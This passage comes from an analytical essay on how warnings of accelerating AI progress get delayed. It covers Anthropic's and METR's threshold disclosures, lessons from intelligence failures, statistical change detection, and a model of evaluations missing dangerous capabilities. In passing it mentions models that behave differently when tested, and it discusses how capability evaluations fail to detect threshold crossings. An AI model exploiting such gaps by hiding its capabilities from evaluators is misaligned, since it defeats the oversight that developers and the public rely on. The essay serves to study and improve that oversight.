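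Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the full version, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for thinking AI caused most of the current speed-up. Mowshowitz adds that it redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. So readers can check part of the evidence on pace, but very little on cause or on what might come next.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as a way to avoid speeding up other developers. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to determine by how much. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and regretted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

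METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain about it. The hidden evidence was therefore not necessarily all more alarming than what METR could publish. The team still relied on it in moving from an index estimate as low as 1.1 under some methods to a judgement of "about twice".

### The disclosures of November

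In the first week of November, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra replied on 6 November that the company seemed to have crossed it already, based on METR's report and the wording of the policy. On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had determined the threshold was met.

The warning had lost time at several points along the way, for different reasons.

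| When | What held the warning back | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| February | Saturated tests and a coarse survey | Not measured |
| June to November | Forecasters doubted that AI was speeding up research so much | Not believed |
| August | Anthropic published "not yet" and kept "plausible" private | Not passed on |
| November | Redactions removed most of the key evidence | Not passed on, so harder to believe |

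The doubters had some excuse. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's staff had the best evidence and still disagreed. The last three losses also do not explain all of the delay. In February there were only about four months of data since the pace had begun to change, so even perfect tests might not have distinguished the change from noise.

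### An admission delayed, or a noisy measure near a line

One reading is that incentives delayed Anthropic's admission that it might be near the threshold. The company had an estimate of almost exactly two and chose the word "not". Under its definition, it could act on an expectation and a plausible cause, so it should have declared early. In February it had said that its models did not need certain mitigations because the models fell short of its thresholds, and crossing one would have weakened that argument. In late September it still published a cautious figure, "at least" 1.5 times, in the system card for Opus 5.5. It did not concede that the threshold might be near until the week METR published, when Anthropic was also about to sell shares to investors who could sue over a misleading statement.

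The other reading is that the measure was noisy and close to the threshold, and that the company was unusually open about it. Nobody could have shown in July that the factor was 2.0 and not 1.8. Anthropic invited METR in, gave it more access than it had expected, and let it publish the conclusion that the threshold had plausibly been crossed. METR's access began two days before the August report appeared, so Anthropic had good reason to expect an outsider to compare the public and private versions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also publicly urged the industry to slow down on 12 September, in the middle of METR's investigation, because AI was increasingly building its successors.

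The share sale doesn't clearly support either reading. Faster research makes a company look more valuable, so Anthropic had a reason to tell investors about the acceleration as well as a reason to avoid alarming regulators.

Noise explains most of the delay in reaching a determination. An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 would have justified saying "we don't know" in August and for some time afterwards. But noise can't explain why Anthropic told METR that it didn't know and told the public "not yet". The need to protect secrets can't explain it either, because publishing the words "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2" would have revealed nothing about how to train a model. This omission is the clearest case here of a warning that was measured but not passed on to the public. It may have been a choice to avoid trouble, or only an editor's preference for a simple sentence. Anthropic's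 dated internal estimates from July to November would help show which, because they would show when its central estimate first passed two and how long the company then waited.

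## Why warnings that arrive are not believed: lessons from intelligence failures

A warning can reach the right people in full and still fail because they don't believe it. There are few finished cases of this fourth loss in AI, but governments have investigated military ones at length. Before the attacks on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and on Israel in 1973 and 2023, officials had evidence of what was coming and discounted it. In 2002 American officials made the opposite mistake and wrongly believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

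### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet in Hawaii. Wohlstetter used "signal" for evidence of the danger that is actually coming and "noise" for the irrelevant or conflicting evidence around it.

The United States had plenty of signals before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Its codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and ten days beforehand Washington sent its commanders in Hawaii a war warning. But other intelligence pointed to an attack on Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, as History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts, and earlier false alarms had made the United States less vigilant. Planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it couldn't hope to win.

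Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, officials in Washington kept most of the decoded Japanese messages from the commanders in Hawaii. The army commander there took the war warning as a reason to guard against sabotage. On the morning of the attack, two radar operators reported a large group of approaching aircraft to a duty officer, who was expecting American bombers and told them not to worry. Some of the evidence pointing to other targets was also correct, since Japan attacked the Philippines a few hours later.

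The economist Thomas Schelling blamed intelligence failures on "a poverty of expectations" more than on any lack of skill in reading signals. He meant that governments prepare for a few familiar dangers, which may not be the likely ones.

### The concept of 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), put most of the blame on a belief known in Israeli military intelligence as "the conception": Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had the air power to strike Israel's airfields, and Syria wouldn't attack without Egypt. As long as Egypt lacked the aircraft, analysts could rule out war on both fronts, whatever the armies on the ground were doing.

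The Egyptian and Syrian armies were deploying in unprecedented numbers. Brookings' *Enigma* also describes a secret visit to Israel on 25 September, during which Jordan's King Hussein warned its leaders about Syria's preparations. Israeli military intelligence explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise and the Syrian one as defensive. The day before the attack, it still rated the probability of war as "low" or even "lower than low". It reversed that assessment at about 4.30 on the morning of the attack, but predicted a start at 6 p.m., four hours later than the actual one.

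The warning signs got no further than military intelligence's research department. No other body in the country assessed intelligence, so the cabinet had no second opinion. The director had also promised the army enough notice to call up its reserves. The army relied on this promise so completely that it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone.

A false alarm that spring had made it seem wise to doubt warnings of war. Egypt had appeared to be preparing to attack, and Israel partly mobilised at considerable expense, but no attack came. Military intelligence had rated the danger low then too, so its director went into the autumn with a reputation for having been right.

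Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* defends the analysts, arguing that every government must act on some assumption and that theirs, the conception, was flexible rather than dogmatic. The head of research told the commission much the same, but the commission found that his department's assessments had never departed from the conception. Analysts may never revise an assumption even when they sincerely consider it open to revision.

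### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, inspectors found neither stockpiles nor active programmes. According to the Arms Control Association, a presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

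According to RFE/RL (2005), the commission found that analysts had little evidence and interpreted it on the assumption that Saddam Hussein was still pursuing such weapons. Analysts who expect a government to hide its weapons can explain an empty site as concealment, so no inspection can change their minds. The Israeli analysts of 1973 had explained away troop movements in the same way.

In this case, the doubts got lost. Officials suspected that some sources were untrustworthy, and in several cases knew it, according to The Vindicator's *INTELLIGENCE Report*. The October estimate stated that the agencies lacked specific information on many key aspects of the weapons programmes. But according to an internal review led by Richard Kerr, a former CIA deputy director, close personal contact with policymakers had probably made the conclusions sound more certain than the facts allowed. The review's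 explanation, quoted in Jeffrey Lewis's *Kerr Report* (2005), was that such conversations lack the formal caveats of written reports. The review also found that three separate drafters had written the estimate in a rush.

Whether the White House wanted this answer and pushed for it is a separate question. The commission's co-chairman said it had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that without that examination, nobody could tell whether analysts needed to be pushed harder, as the commission recommended, or had already been pushed too hard.

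### The plan called Jericho Wall

On 7 October 2023, fighters from Hamas, which ruled Gaza, crossed into Israel and killed about 1,200 people. Bergman and Goldman revealed in *Israel knew Hamas' attack plan more than a year ago* that Israel had obtained the battle plan more than a year earlier. The document, about 40 pages long and code-named "Jericho Wall" by Israel, described a barrage of rockets, drones to knock out the border cameras, and gunmen arriving by paraglider, motorcycle and on foot, all of which happened. But the plan gave no date, and Israeli experts thought it was beyond Hamas's abilities. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports that the army's Gaza division called the plan a "compass", meaning that Hamas knew where it wanted to go but hadn't got there.

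In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, warned that a day-long Hamas exercise closely matched Hamas's attack plan. The fighters even used the Quran quotation at the top of the document. A colonel dismissed the scenario as "totally imaginative" and proposed waiting patiently, according to The Jerusalem Post. Several colleagues supported the analyst, and one recalled that the 1973 attack had seemed imaginary too.

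*Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) quotes another warning. Days before the attack, a sergeant in Unit 8200 known as V wrote that Jericho Wall was "no longer a plan only on paper". Soldiers who watched the border had raised similar alarms. Hanauer and Connell blame a rigid hierarchy in which officers stifled dissent, especially from women.

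Israel's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, learned of the plan only after the attack, according to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*. Some senior officers who reviewed it didn't know that intelligence had found an earlier version in 2018, so they couldn't see that Hamas had been developing the idea for years. In September 2023 the army set up "red teams" to challenge the prevailing view, but they largely agreed with it and concluded that Hamas's leader did not want to escalate.

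Israel had also stopped collecting some of the evidence. Unit 8200 no longer listened to Hamas's walkie-talkies because it considered doing so a waste of effort, and it had cut its coverage of Gaza at night and at weekends. Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that the army's worst-case scenario for a raid involved about 70 attackers, but around 5,000 came.

Five warning signs arrived on the evening and night before Hamas invaded Israel. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that officers explained each one away, mainly because similar things had happened before. One sign was that Hamas members had activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards. Michigan Public (2025) puts the number at 45 and reports that agents dismissed it because about as many had been activated at the same time the year before. But Zitun reports that Hamas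 had originally planned to invade during the Jewish High Holidays of 2022, almost exactly a year earlier. The earlier activations that reassured the agents may therefore have been a sign of an attack that Hamas postponed.

Several weak signs can together be strong evidence, as with the five analysts in the earlier example. But that calculation assumes the signs are independent, and a large exercise would also have produced most of these five signs. The officers were wrong to be so sure it was an exercise. They didn't raise the alert level, partly to avoid showing Hamas that Israel was watching.

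The inquiries disagree about how much anyone knew. One of the army's investigations, published in February 2025, found that nobody had detected any sign of the attack in advance, "not even at the lowest intelligence level". This is hard to reconcile with V's email, unless the investigators meant that nobody had foreseen the date. An expert panel that reviewed the army's investigations later that year concluded that Israel hadn't lacked intelligence. According to Israel National News, the panel thought a professional analysis of the intelligence the army already had could have prompted an alert.

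Neither of these inquiries had the broad powers of a state commission, and a later panel on Jericho Wall could examine only the military. On 25 November 2026 Israel's parliament voted 65 to 50 in a preliminary reading to create a state commission, which Benjamin Netanyahu had long opposed. Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026) reports that the bill has to pass three more readings.

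### The arithmetic of disbelief

Officials who ignore an alarm may be reasoning correctly. Suppose the chance of an attack in any month is 1%, and an alarm sounds before 80% of attacks and in 10% of quiet months. When it sounds,

P(attack) = (0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.075

Over 1,000 months there would be 10 attacks, 8 of them with an alarm, and 99 false alarms. An official who dismissed every alarm would be right more than nine times in ten.

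Acting on a warning can be right even when it is "probably nothing". Under the rule for declaring a threshold crossed, a 7.5% probability justifies action if a miss does more than about 12 times as much harm as a false alarm. The Agranat Commission reasoned similarly when it held that the chief of staff should have recommended a partial mobilisation a week before the war, and a large one the day before, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear.

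Repeated false alarms make warnings harder to believe, even when the alarm system works as well as its makers claim. An official might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the system works as described and a 50% chance that it is worthless. A worthless system would sound in 10% of months whether or not an attack was coming, so only 1% of its alarms would be real. Each false alarm makes the official slightly more inclined to think the system is worthless.

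| False alarms in a row | Chance of this run if the system works | Official's confidence that it works | Official's estimate that the next alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 79% | 45% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 68% | 42% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 46% | 34% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 21% | 21% | 2.3% |

If the official thinks a miss would be 24 times as harmful as a false alarm, they should act when the chance that an alarm is real is above 4%. The official therefore acts on the first three alarms and, if all of them prove false, ignores the fourth. A system that works will begin with three false alarms 79% of the time, so most such officials would soon stop responding to it, even though the true chance that its next alarm is real is still 7.5%, nearly twice the 4% threshold.

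Real officials, unlike this one, update their beliefs imperfectly, get tired and embarrassed, and have to justify each mobilisation to the people who paid for it. Worse, an alarm that works can look false, because an enemy who sees the mobilisation may call off the attack, and the money then appears to have been spent on nothing.

### Why Betts thought failure inevitable

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that no reorganisation can prevent intelligence failures. Evidence is ambiguous, people are ambivalent about it, and reforms decay once the disaster that prompted them fades. Betts thought the worst failures come mainly from leaders' psychology, because leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. The usual remedies either are impractical, given how little time leaders have, or create new problems while solving old ones.

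Betts lists worst-case analysis as one remedy, in which analysts assume the most dangerous reading of the evidence. Suppose this raises the share of attacks preceded by an alarm from 80% to 95%, but also raises false alarms from 10% of quiet months to 30%. Over 1,000 months, 10 of them with attacks, the analysts would catch one or two more attacks and raise 198 more false alarms. Only 3% of their alarms would be real, and officials would tire of them faster. A false alarm can also start a war, as in Iraq.

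Betts was similarly sceptical of devil's advocates, people assigned to argue against the majority, because their colleagues know they would have objected to anything. Israel set up an office of this kind after 1973, and it did not prevent the surprise of 2023. The red teams of that September show another weakness, since people told to challenge a belief may end up sharing it.

The two Israeli inquiries point to opposite reforms. In 1973 a single department assessed all the intelligence, and the commission blamed the lack of competing opinions. In 2023 several bodies each had part of the intelligence, and the army's investigators thought an alert would have been likely if one authority had seen all of it.

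Reforms have decayed in the United States. Hanauer and Connell report that the country abolished its senior intelligence post for warning in 2011, on the grounds that every analyst is responsible for warning, even though analysts get little or no training in it.

Betts's argument is strongest against reforms that only change the threshold for raising an alarm. It doesn't rule out improving the evidence, which can reduce both false alarms and missed threats.

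### Warnings that worked

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Dahl (2013) compared intelligence failures with successes. He found that a warning works only if decision makers are willing to listen and the intelligence is precise and tactical, meaning that it concerns a particular attack rather than a general danger.

The Battle of Midway, six months after Pearl Harbor, met both conditions. American codebreakers knew that Japan was about to attack a place it called "AF", and suspected that this was the island of Midway. To check, they had the base there report by radio that its water plant had broken down. Soon afterwards, they decoded a Japanese report that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz believed the codebreakers, sent his carriers to wait near Midway, and won the battle.

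In the base-rate calculation, reducing false alarms raises the chance that an alarm is real far more than catching every attack does. If better evidence cuts false alarms from 10% of quiet months to 1%, and alarms still precede 80% of attacks, that chance rises from 7.5% to 45%. If alarms preceded every attack but false alarms stayed at 10%, it would rise only to 9%. The water message was strong evidence for the same reason, since it was very unlikely to appear unless AF was Midway.

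Precise evidence often comes late. The warning Israel received on the morning of 6 October 1973 gave the day of the attack, and the government believed it, but had less than ten hours to call up an army. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, by Blum and Paté-Cornell, treats this as a choice the analyst faces at every moment between warning now and waiting to learn more.

It is also unclear what counts as a precise warning. *The fallacy of unambiguous warning* argues that any such label is subjective. Jericho Wall described the method of attack in detail but gave no date. If we call it too vague because officials ignored it, but would have called it precise if they had acted on it, then Dahl's first condition can't be tested.

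Dahl and Betts both think that the second condition, decision makers' willingness to listen, matters a great deal, but Betts doubts that any institution can secure it. Nimitz had taken command because of Pearl Harbor, which suggests that officials may listen best just after a disaster. But in 2002, a year after the attacks of 11 September, American leaders were very ready to listen to warnings that were wrong.

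### Hindsight and the missing successes

All of these histories come from people who knew the outcome. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told some participants but not others how an obscure historical event had turned out. Those who were told rated that outcome as having been more likely, and they were mostly unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. An inquiry can't avoid this hindsight bias by being careful, because its members can't forget that the attack happened.

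Inquiries also examine a biased sample. The introduction to an interview with Betts in War Room, a US Army War College publication, notes that successes far outnumber failures but attract less attention. In the alarm system example, the 2 unannounced attacks would each get an inquiry, while the 99 false alarms would leave few traces. V's warnings are famous because V was right. To judge whether the colonel should have believed such warnings, we would need to know how many other sergeants were equally sure of attacks that never came, and nobody has published that number.

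Inquiries are also political. Avi Shlaim's *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (1976) notes that Egypt's President Nasser dismissed his intelligence chief after the defeat of 1967, although an Israeli first strike had been part of Nasser's own strategy. The Agranat Commission recommended removing the director of military intelligence and the chief of staff, but it cleared the defence minister, who had relied on their advice.

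Still, some failures can't be excused as obvious only in hindsight. Even without knowing the outcome, people could have seen in the summer of 2023 that the chief of staff should be told about a captured invasion plan.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

AI companies have an easier task in some ways. Egypt and Hamas deliberately made their preparations look like exercises, whereas usually nobody is trying to make a benchmark score misleading. The exceptions are models that behave differently when tested and companies that want to mislead outsiders.

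A company can also repeat its measurements, which the officers on duty on 6 October could not. As in the earlier example of a second test, results that agree can quickly make an initially unlikely conclusion probable, but only if the tests have different sources of error. Three benchmarks that all favour the same style of training share a source of error, so together they provide evidence closer to that of one test than three.

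The base rate of jumps in AI capabilities is much less certain than the base rate in the example of the attack alarm. AI Impacts found about one large jump per thousand years of a given technological trend. If that rate applied to AI, a positive result from a test as good as that alarm would leave the chance of a jump this month below one in a thousand. Someone who thinks AI progress breaks from its trend every two years or so, which recent history makes plausible, would put the chance at about one in four after the same result. Two people who assume these different rates could agree on every detail of the test and still disagree about whether to act.

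Such disagreements also take longer to settle in AI. Everyone soon knows whether a predicted war has come, but analysts may argue for a year about whether a reported doubling in the speed of progress was a jump, a change of pace or the result of a flattering choice of benchmarks. So nobody builds up the record of hits and false alarms that would show whose warnings deserve trust.

People can hold fixed beliefs on either side of the debate over whether AI progress will be abrupt. Someone convinced that progress is always gradual can attribute each surprising score to contaminated training data or an unusual benchmark. Someone convinced that an explosion in capabilities is near can treat an ordinary score as proof and a disappointing one as a sign that the company is hiding its best model. Intelligence analysts made the same mistake about Iraq when they took the lack of evidence for weapons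 programs as a sign of concealment. Several forecasters who underestimated AI in early 2026 revised their dates within months, but employees who face pressure to agree with their managers may find it harder to change their minds.

In 1973, Israel's director of military intelligence could have asked himself which Egyptian troop movements, if any, would convince him that war was coming. Before the next model's results arrive, an AI analyst can similarly write down which scores would count against their view. If no score would, more testing won't change the analyst's mind.

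Some responses to an alarm also take far fewer resources than calling up an army. If catching a real change early would prevent harm 100 times as great as the burden of a week of extra tests, the tests are worth running whenever the chance of a change is above about 1%. A company can therefore think an alarm is probably false and still have good reason to run the tests.

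## What statistical monitoring could detect, and how soon

Nobody can tell a change in the pace of AI progress from ordinary error until enough test results have come in. This wait, called the detection delay, depends mostly on how noisy the results are and how often new ones arrive. Factories have the same problem, because a machine that slips out of adjustment produces only a few slightly odd measurements at first. The statistical tests developed for factories also work on capability scores.

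### The cumulative-sum test

A rule that judges each reading by itself wastes whatever the earlier readings showed. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe the standard remedy, the cumulative-sum test or CUSUM. The analyst first writes each reading as z, its distance above the old trend divided by its usual error. A running total S then changes with every reading:

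S = max(0, previous S + z − k)

The alarm sounds when S passes a limit, h. Subtracting k makes the total drift downwards while nothing has changed. The floor at zero prevents a long quiet period from building up a deficit that a later rise would first have to make good. Here are six readings with k = 0.5, where the change begins at the fourth:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
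| z | 0.6 | −1.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| S | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 4.7 |

With h = 4, the alarm sounds at the sixth reading. If the errors are normally distributed, each z − 0.5 is the natural logarithm of how many times as probable the reading is if the average has risen by one standard error than if it hasn't. A total of 4.7 therefore means that the last three readings are about 110 times as probable with such a rise as without one.

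By default, the statistics program JMP sets k to half the shift the user wants to detect. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that no other k detects a shift of that size sooner at the same rate of false alarms. A smaller k is better for detecting smaller shifts but slower to detect large ones.

Raising the limit h makes false alarms rarer but delays detection of a real rise. SAS, a maker of statistical software, publishes the average waits before an alarm. The table gives these waits for k = 0.5 and a rise of one standard error, and converts them to calendar time assuming one reading every two months.

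| h | Readings between false alarms | Readings to detect the rise | Time between false alarms | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4.5 | 6 years | 9 months |
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 | 20 years | 13 months |
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 | 56 years | 17 months |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 | 155 years | 21 months |

Each step up in h roughly triples the time between false alarms and costs about two more readings. This fits a general rule that Xie and colleagues give for long intervals between false alarms:

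delay ≈ ln(readings between false alarms) / D

D measures how much the readings differ before and after the change. It equals δ²/2 when normally distributed readings rise by δ standard errors. For a rise of one standard error, D is 0.5, so tripling the interval between false alarms delays detection by ln 3 / 0.5, or about 2.2 readings. For a rise half as large, it delays detection by four times as many readings.

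For a single index, h = 5 would be far too cautious, since it would give a false alarm about once in 155 years, and frontier AI has existed for only a small fraction of that time. But someone who ran the test with h = 4 on 50 benchmarks would get a false alarm about every seven readings, or once in 13 months, if the errors were independent. People who watch many indicators therefore need a higher limit on each one, and have to accept that they will detect real changes later.

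### A doubling of pace

The detection delays in that table apply to a one-time jump in scores. A change in the rate of improvement needs a separate calculation, because the gap between the scores and the old trend keeps growing.

Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, with a new record every seven or eight weeks. Its 90% range for the next record-setting model in June spanned 8 points, which corresponds to a typical error of about 2.4 points. As an example based on these figures, suppose the pace doubles from 14 to 28 points a year, a new model comes out every two months, and each score has a typical error of 2.5 points.

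If the analyst knows the old trend exactly and rules out a level jump, everything above the old line counts as evidence of a faster pace. The standard error of the estimated extra pace is

2.5 / √(Σt²)

where t is the time of each release, in years since the change. With releases after two and four months, t is 1/6 and 2/6, so Σt² is 5/36 and the standard error is 6.7 points a year. The true extra pace of 14 is 2.1 times that.

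If a jump may also have happened, pace can't be inferred from the height of the new scores, because a jump would explain it too. Pace has to be estimated from the slope among the new scores alone, so t in the formula becomes t − t̄, the distance of each release from the average release date.

| Months since the change | Points above the old trend | Extra pace in standard errors, no jump allowed | Extra pace in standard errors, jump allowed |
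|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 0.9 | – |
| 4 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 9.3 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 11.7 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 14.0 | 8.9 | 3.9 |

The change reaches two standard errors after four months if the analyst rules out a jump, and after eight months otherwise. Without noise, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4 would raise an alarm at the third release, after six months, but it wouldn't show which kind of change had occurred.

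These are typical times, and bad luck can lengthen them. When the expected result is 2.1 standard errors, the actual result falls short of 2 almost half the time. For a 90% chance of reaching 2, the expected result must be about 3.3, which takes six months without a jump and twelve with one. These times also assume that the analyst knows the old trend exactly. If the analyst estimates it from the 12 releases of the previous two years, the four months without a jump become six. The eight months with a jump barely change, because the slope among the new scores is by far the larger source of error.

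When a jump is possible, the wait for two standard errors is roughly

delay ≈ (48 × error² × gap between readings / extra pace²)^(1/3)

with times in years. The cube root is bad news for anyone who hopes to buy speed with more data. Halving the delay takes eight times as many readings, or readings with an error nearly three times smaller. A company that tested a new internal version every month instead of every two would wait six months instead of eight. Halving the error as well would cut the wait to four. But monthly versions would share the quirks of the benchmarks, so the real improvement would be smaller.

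Outsiders would detect the change later, because Anthropic's internal models have led its public ones by about three months. Their delays would be seven and eleven months, rather than four and eight. After eleven months at the new pace, the company would have gained 26 index points, which would have taken 22 months at the old rate.

### How long real changes took to find

| Change | When it began | When somebody published it | Delay |
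|---|---|---|---|
| Near-doubling of pace on Epoch AI's index | April 2024 | Not before 17 December 2025 | At least 20 months |
| Faster trend for reasoning models | September 2024 | April 2026 | 19 months |
| Anthropic's speed-up, as METR estimated it | October 2025 | November 2026 | 12 to 13 months |
| Faster fall in OpenAI's log-perplexity | February 2026 | November 2026 | About 9 months |

The first row comes from a study in which Epoch AI looked for a single bend in the record of best scores. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates, fitted two straight lines that met at each one, and chose the date with the smallest errors. That date was 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. The study can't have appeared before 17 December 2025, when the newest model in its data came out.

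Noise explains only part of the delay. The study had 17 record-setting models over four years, or one every three months. With those gaps and an error of 2.5 points, the cube-root formula gives a delay of about 14 months for a change of 7.1 points a year, even allowing for a possible jump. An analyst could therefore have expected to detect the change by about June 2025. But Epoch AI's index dates only from 2025, so nobody was computing it for most of the delay.

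The date is also much less certain than the change. When Epoch AI repeated the calculation on random resamples of its data, two lines outperformed one 80–90% of the time, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra bend. But the 90% range for the bend's date spanned 17 months, from March 2023 to August 2024. The same method applied to METR's time horizons put the bend in October 2024.

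Part of this disagreement may come from requiring the two trend lines to meet. If scores jump suddenly, a fit that doesn't allow a break has to start bending earlier to reach the higher scores. When a fit to the September 2026 data allows a break, the trend for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the trend for other models on the day OpenAI's o1-mini came out. At the other models' pace of 6 points a year, that gap equals about nine months of progress.

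### Eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight descriptions of the trend. The simplest was one straight line, and another used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. For a third, Epoch AI estimated from the data whether and where a line should bend. Four were smooth curves that steepen over time: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law and an exponential. The last was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

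A curve with more parameters can usually fit past data more closely, so a close fit proves little. The researchers therefore judged each curve by how well it predicted later scores. They fitted it to the scores available at an early date, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They also dropped observations to see whether a different curve would predict best, and prepared the data in four ways, one of which kept more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

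Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best on three of the four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and a mathematics index built for the study. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the data did not establish a growth rate. The choice of model matters for forecasting because two lines describe an acceleration that has already finished, while an exponential describes one that is still going on.

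The winning curve also relies on hindsight, because it depends on knowing which models to count as reasoning models. An analyst in late 2024 might have divided the data elsewhere. Developers made several changes in the same months, including using much more reinforcement learning, and their effects can't be separated in the data.

On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. This coding benchmark gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not aimed at such conditions. But the benchmark had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, enough to detect only a large break. The three measures on which scores did accelerate cover mostly mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train intensively, so they don't show whether progress sped up elsewhere.

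### One model above the trend

A single new reading can settle little about whether progress has sped up. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its best models' AECI scores over time and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this three times, placing the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. With the latest break, the later line was fitted to only two models.

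Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above its old trend. The previous record-holder, Opus 4.6, had come out two months earlier. The score is equally consistent with a sudden jump of 5.8 points, two months of progress at an extra 35 points a year, or a mix of the two, such as a 3-point jump and an extra 17 points a year.

A second model two months later would help to distinguish a jump from a change of pace, but not enough. It should again score 5.8 points above the old trend if there was only a jump, and 11.6 points above it if only the pace changed. If each model's score has a standard error of 2.5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 3.5, so the 5.8-point gap between the two predictions is only 1.6 standard errors.

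The analyst may also have to wait for that second model, because the method ignores any model that doesn't set a record. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored lower, so it didn't count. If progress had gone back to the old line at 14 points a year, Anthropic would not have beaten Mythos Preview's score for about five months.

Anthropic acknowledged that the error bars were large and that it didn't know whether the faster trend would last. Most of its benchmarks were too easy for the model, which made the score imprecise, and another reasonable selection of benchmarks could have raised or lowered it. The company also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears.

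The public index showed no break in the trend. Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5, another Mythos-class model, at 162.5, when the trend for all companies stood at 162.0. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was about 4 points below the trend when it came out in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 was 2 points below it in February. From Opus 4.5 to Fable 5, the company's scores rose at 23 points a year, while the frontier as a whole rose at 14. Anthropic's progress could therefore have sped up a good deal without any change in the general trend.

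In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the blogger Benjamin Todd considered four explanations for Mythos Preview's result. First, it might have been a fluke or a laggard catching up. Second, Anthropic might have increased training computation by an unusually large amount, which it couldn't keep doing. The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was much bigger. Third, AI might have learned general skills that make long tasks easier. Fourth, AI might have begun to speed up the research itself. Only the last two would imply a lasting change of pace, and Todd found the first two more plausible. His reading was fair given a single data point, and METR's evidence against it came only in November.

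### Tests that stop too low

All these calculations assume that scores keep rising when capability does. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled what happens when the tests themselves are weak or missing. They arrange dangerous capabilities on a scale of severity and give the tests at each level a detection rate, r. The evaluator's estimate is the most severe capability that any test has found, so it can be too low but never too high. If a model has passed a danger threshold by a distance x and the detection rate is constant over that stretch, then

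chance of having missed the crossing = exp(−r × x)

In the paper's example, severity runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and models become more dangerous by one unit per time step. One testing programme is four times as sensitive as the other. Rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the published results:

| Testing | Sensitive programme (rate 2) | Weaker programme (rate 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Same effort at every level: never detected | Almost 0% | Just under 10% |
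| Same effort at every level: average lag | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps |
| Few tests above level 6: never detected | About 10% | 40% |
| Few tests above level 6: average lag | Just under 0.5 steps | 1.27 steps |

The weaker programme's average lag falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 when it loses its harder tests, but only because the average excludes undetected crossings. If the threshold lies beyond level 6, where tests are scarce, both programmes miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. A sensitive set of easy tests is then of almost no help in detecting it.

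The estimate is also lower than the true danger by about 1/r on average, or half a unit for the sensitive programme and two units for the weaker one. This bias grows quickly once models pass the level where good tests end. If evaluators put all their effort into tests above the threshold, they see no upward trend as models approach it and have little time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the money between tests near the current frontier and tests near the threshold.

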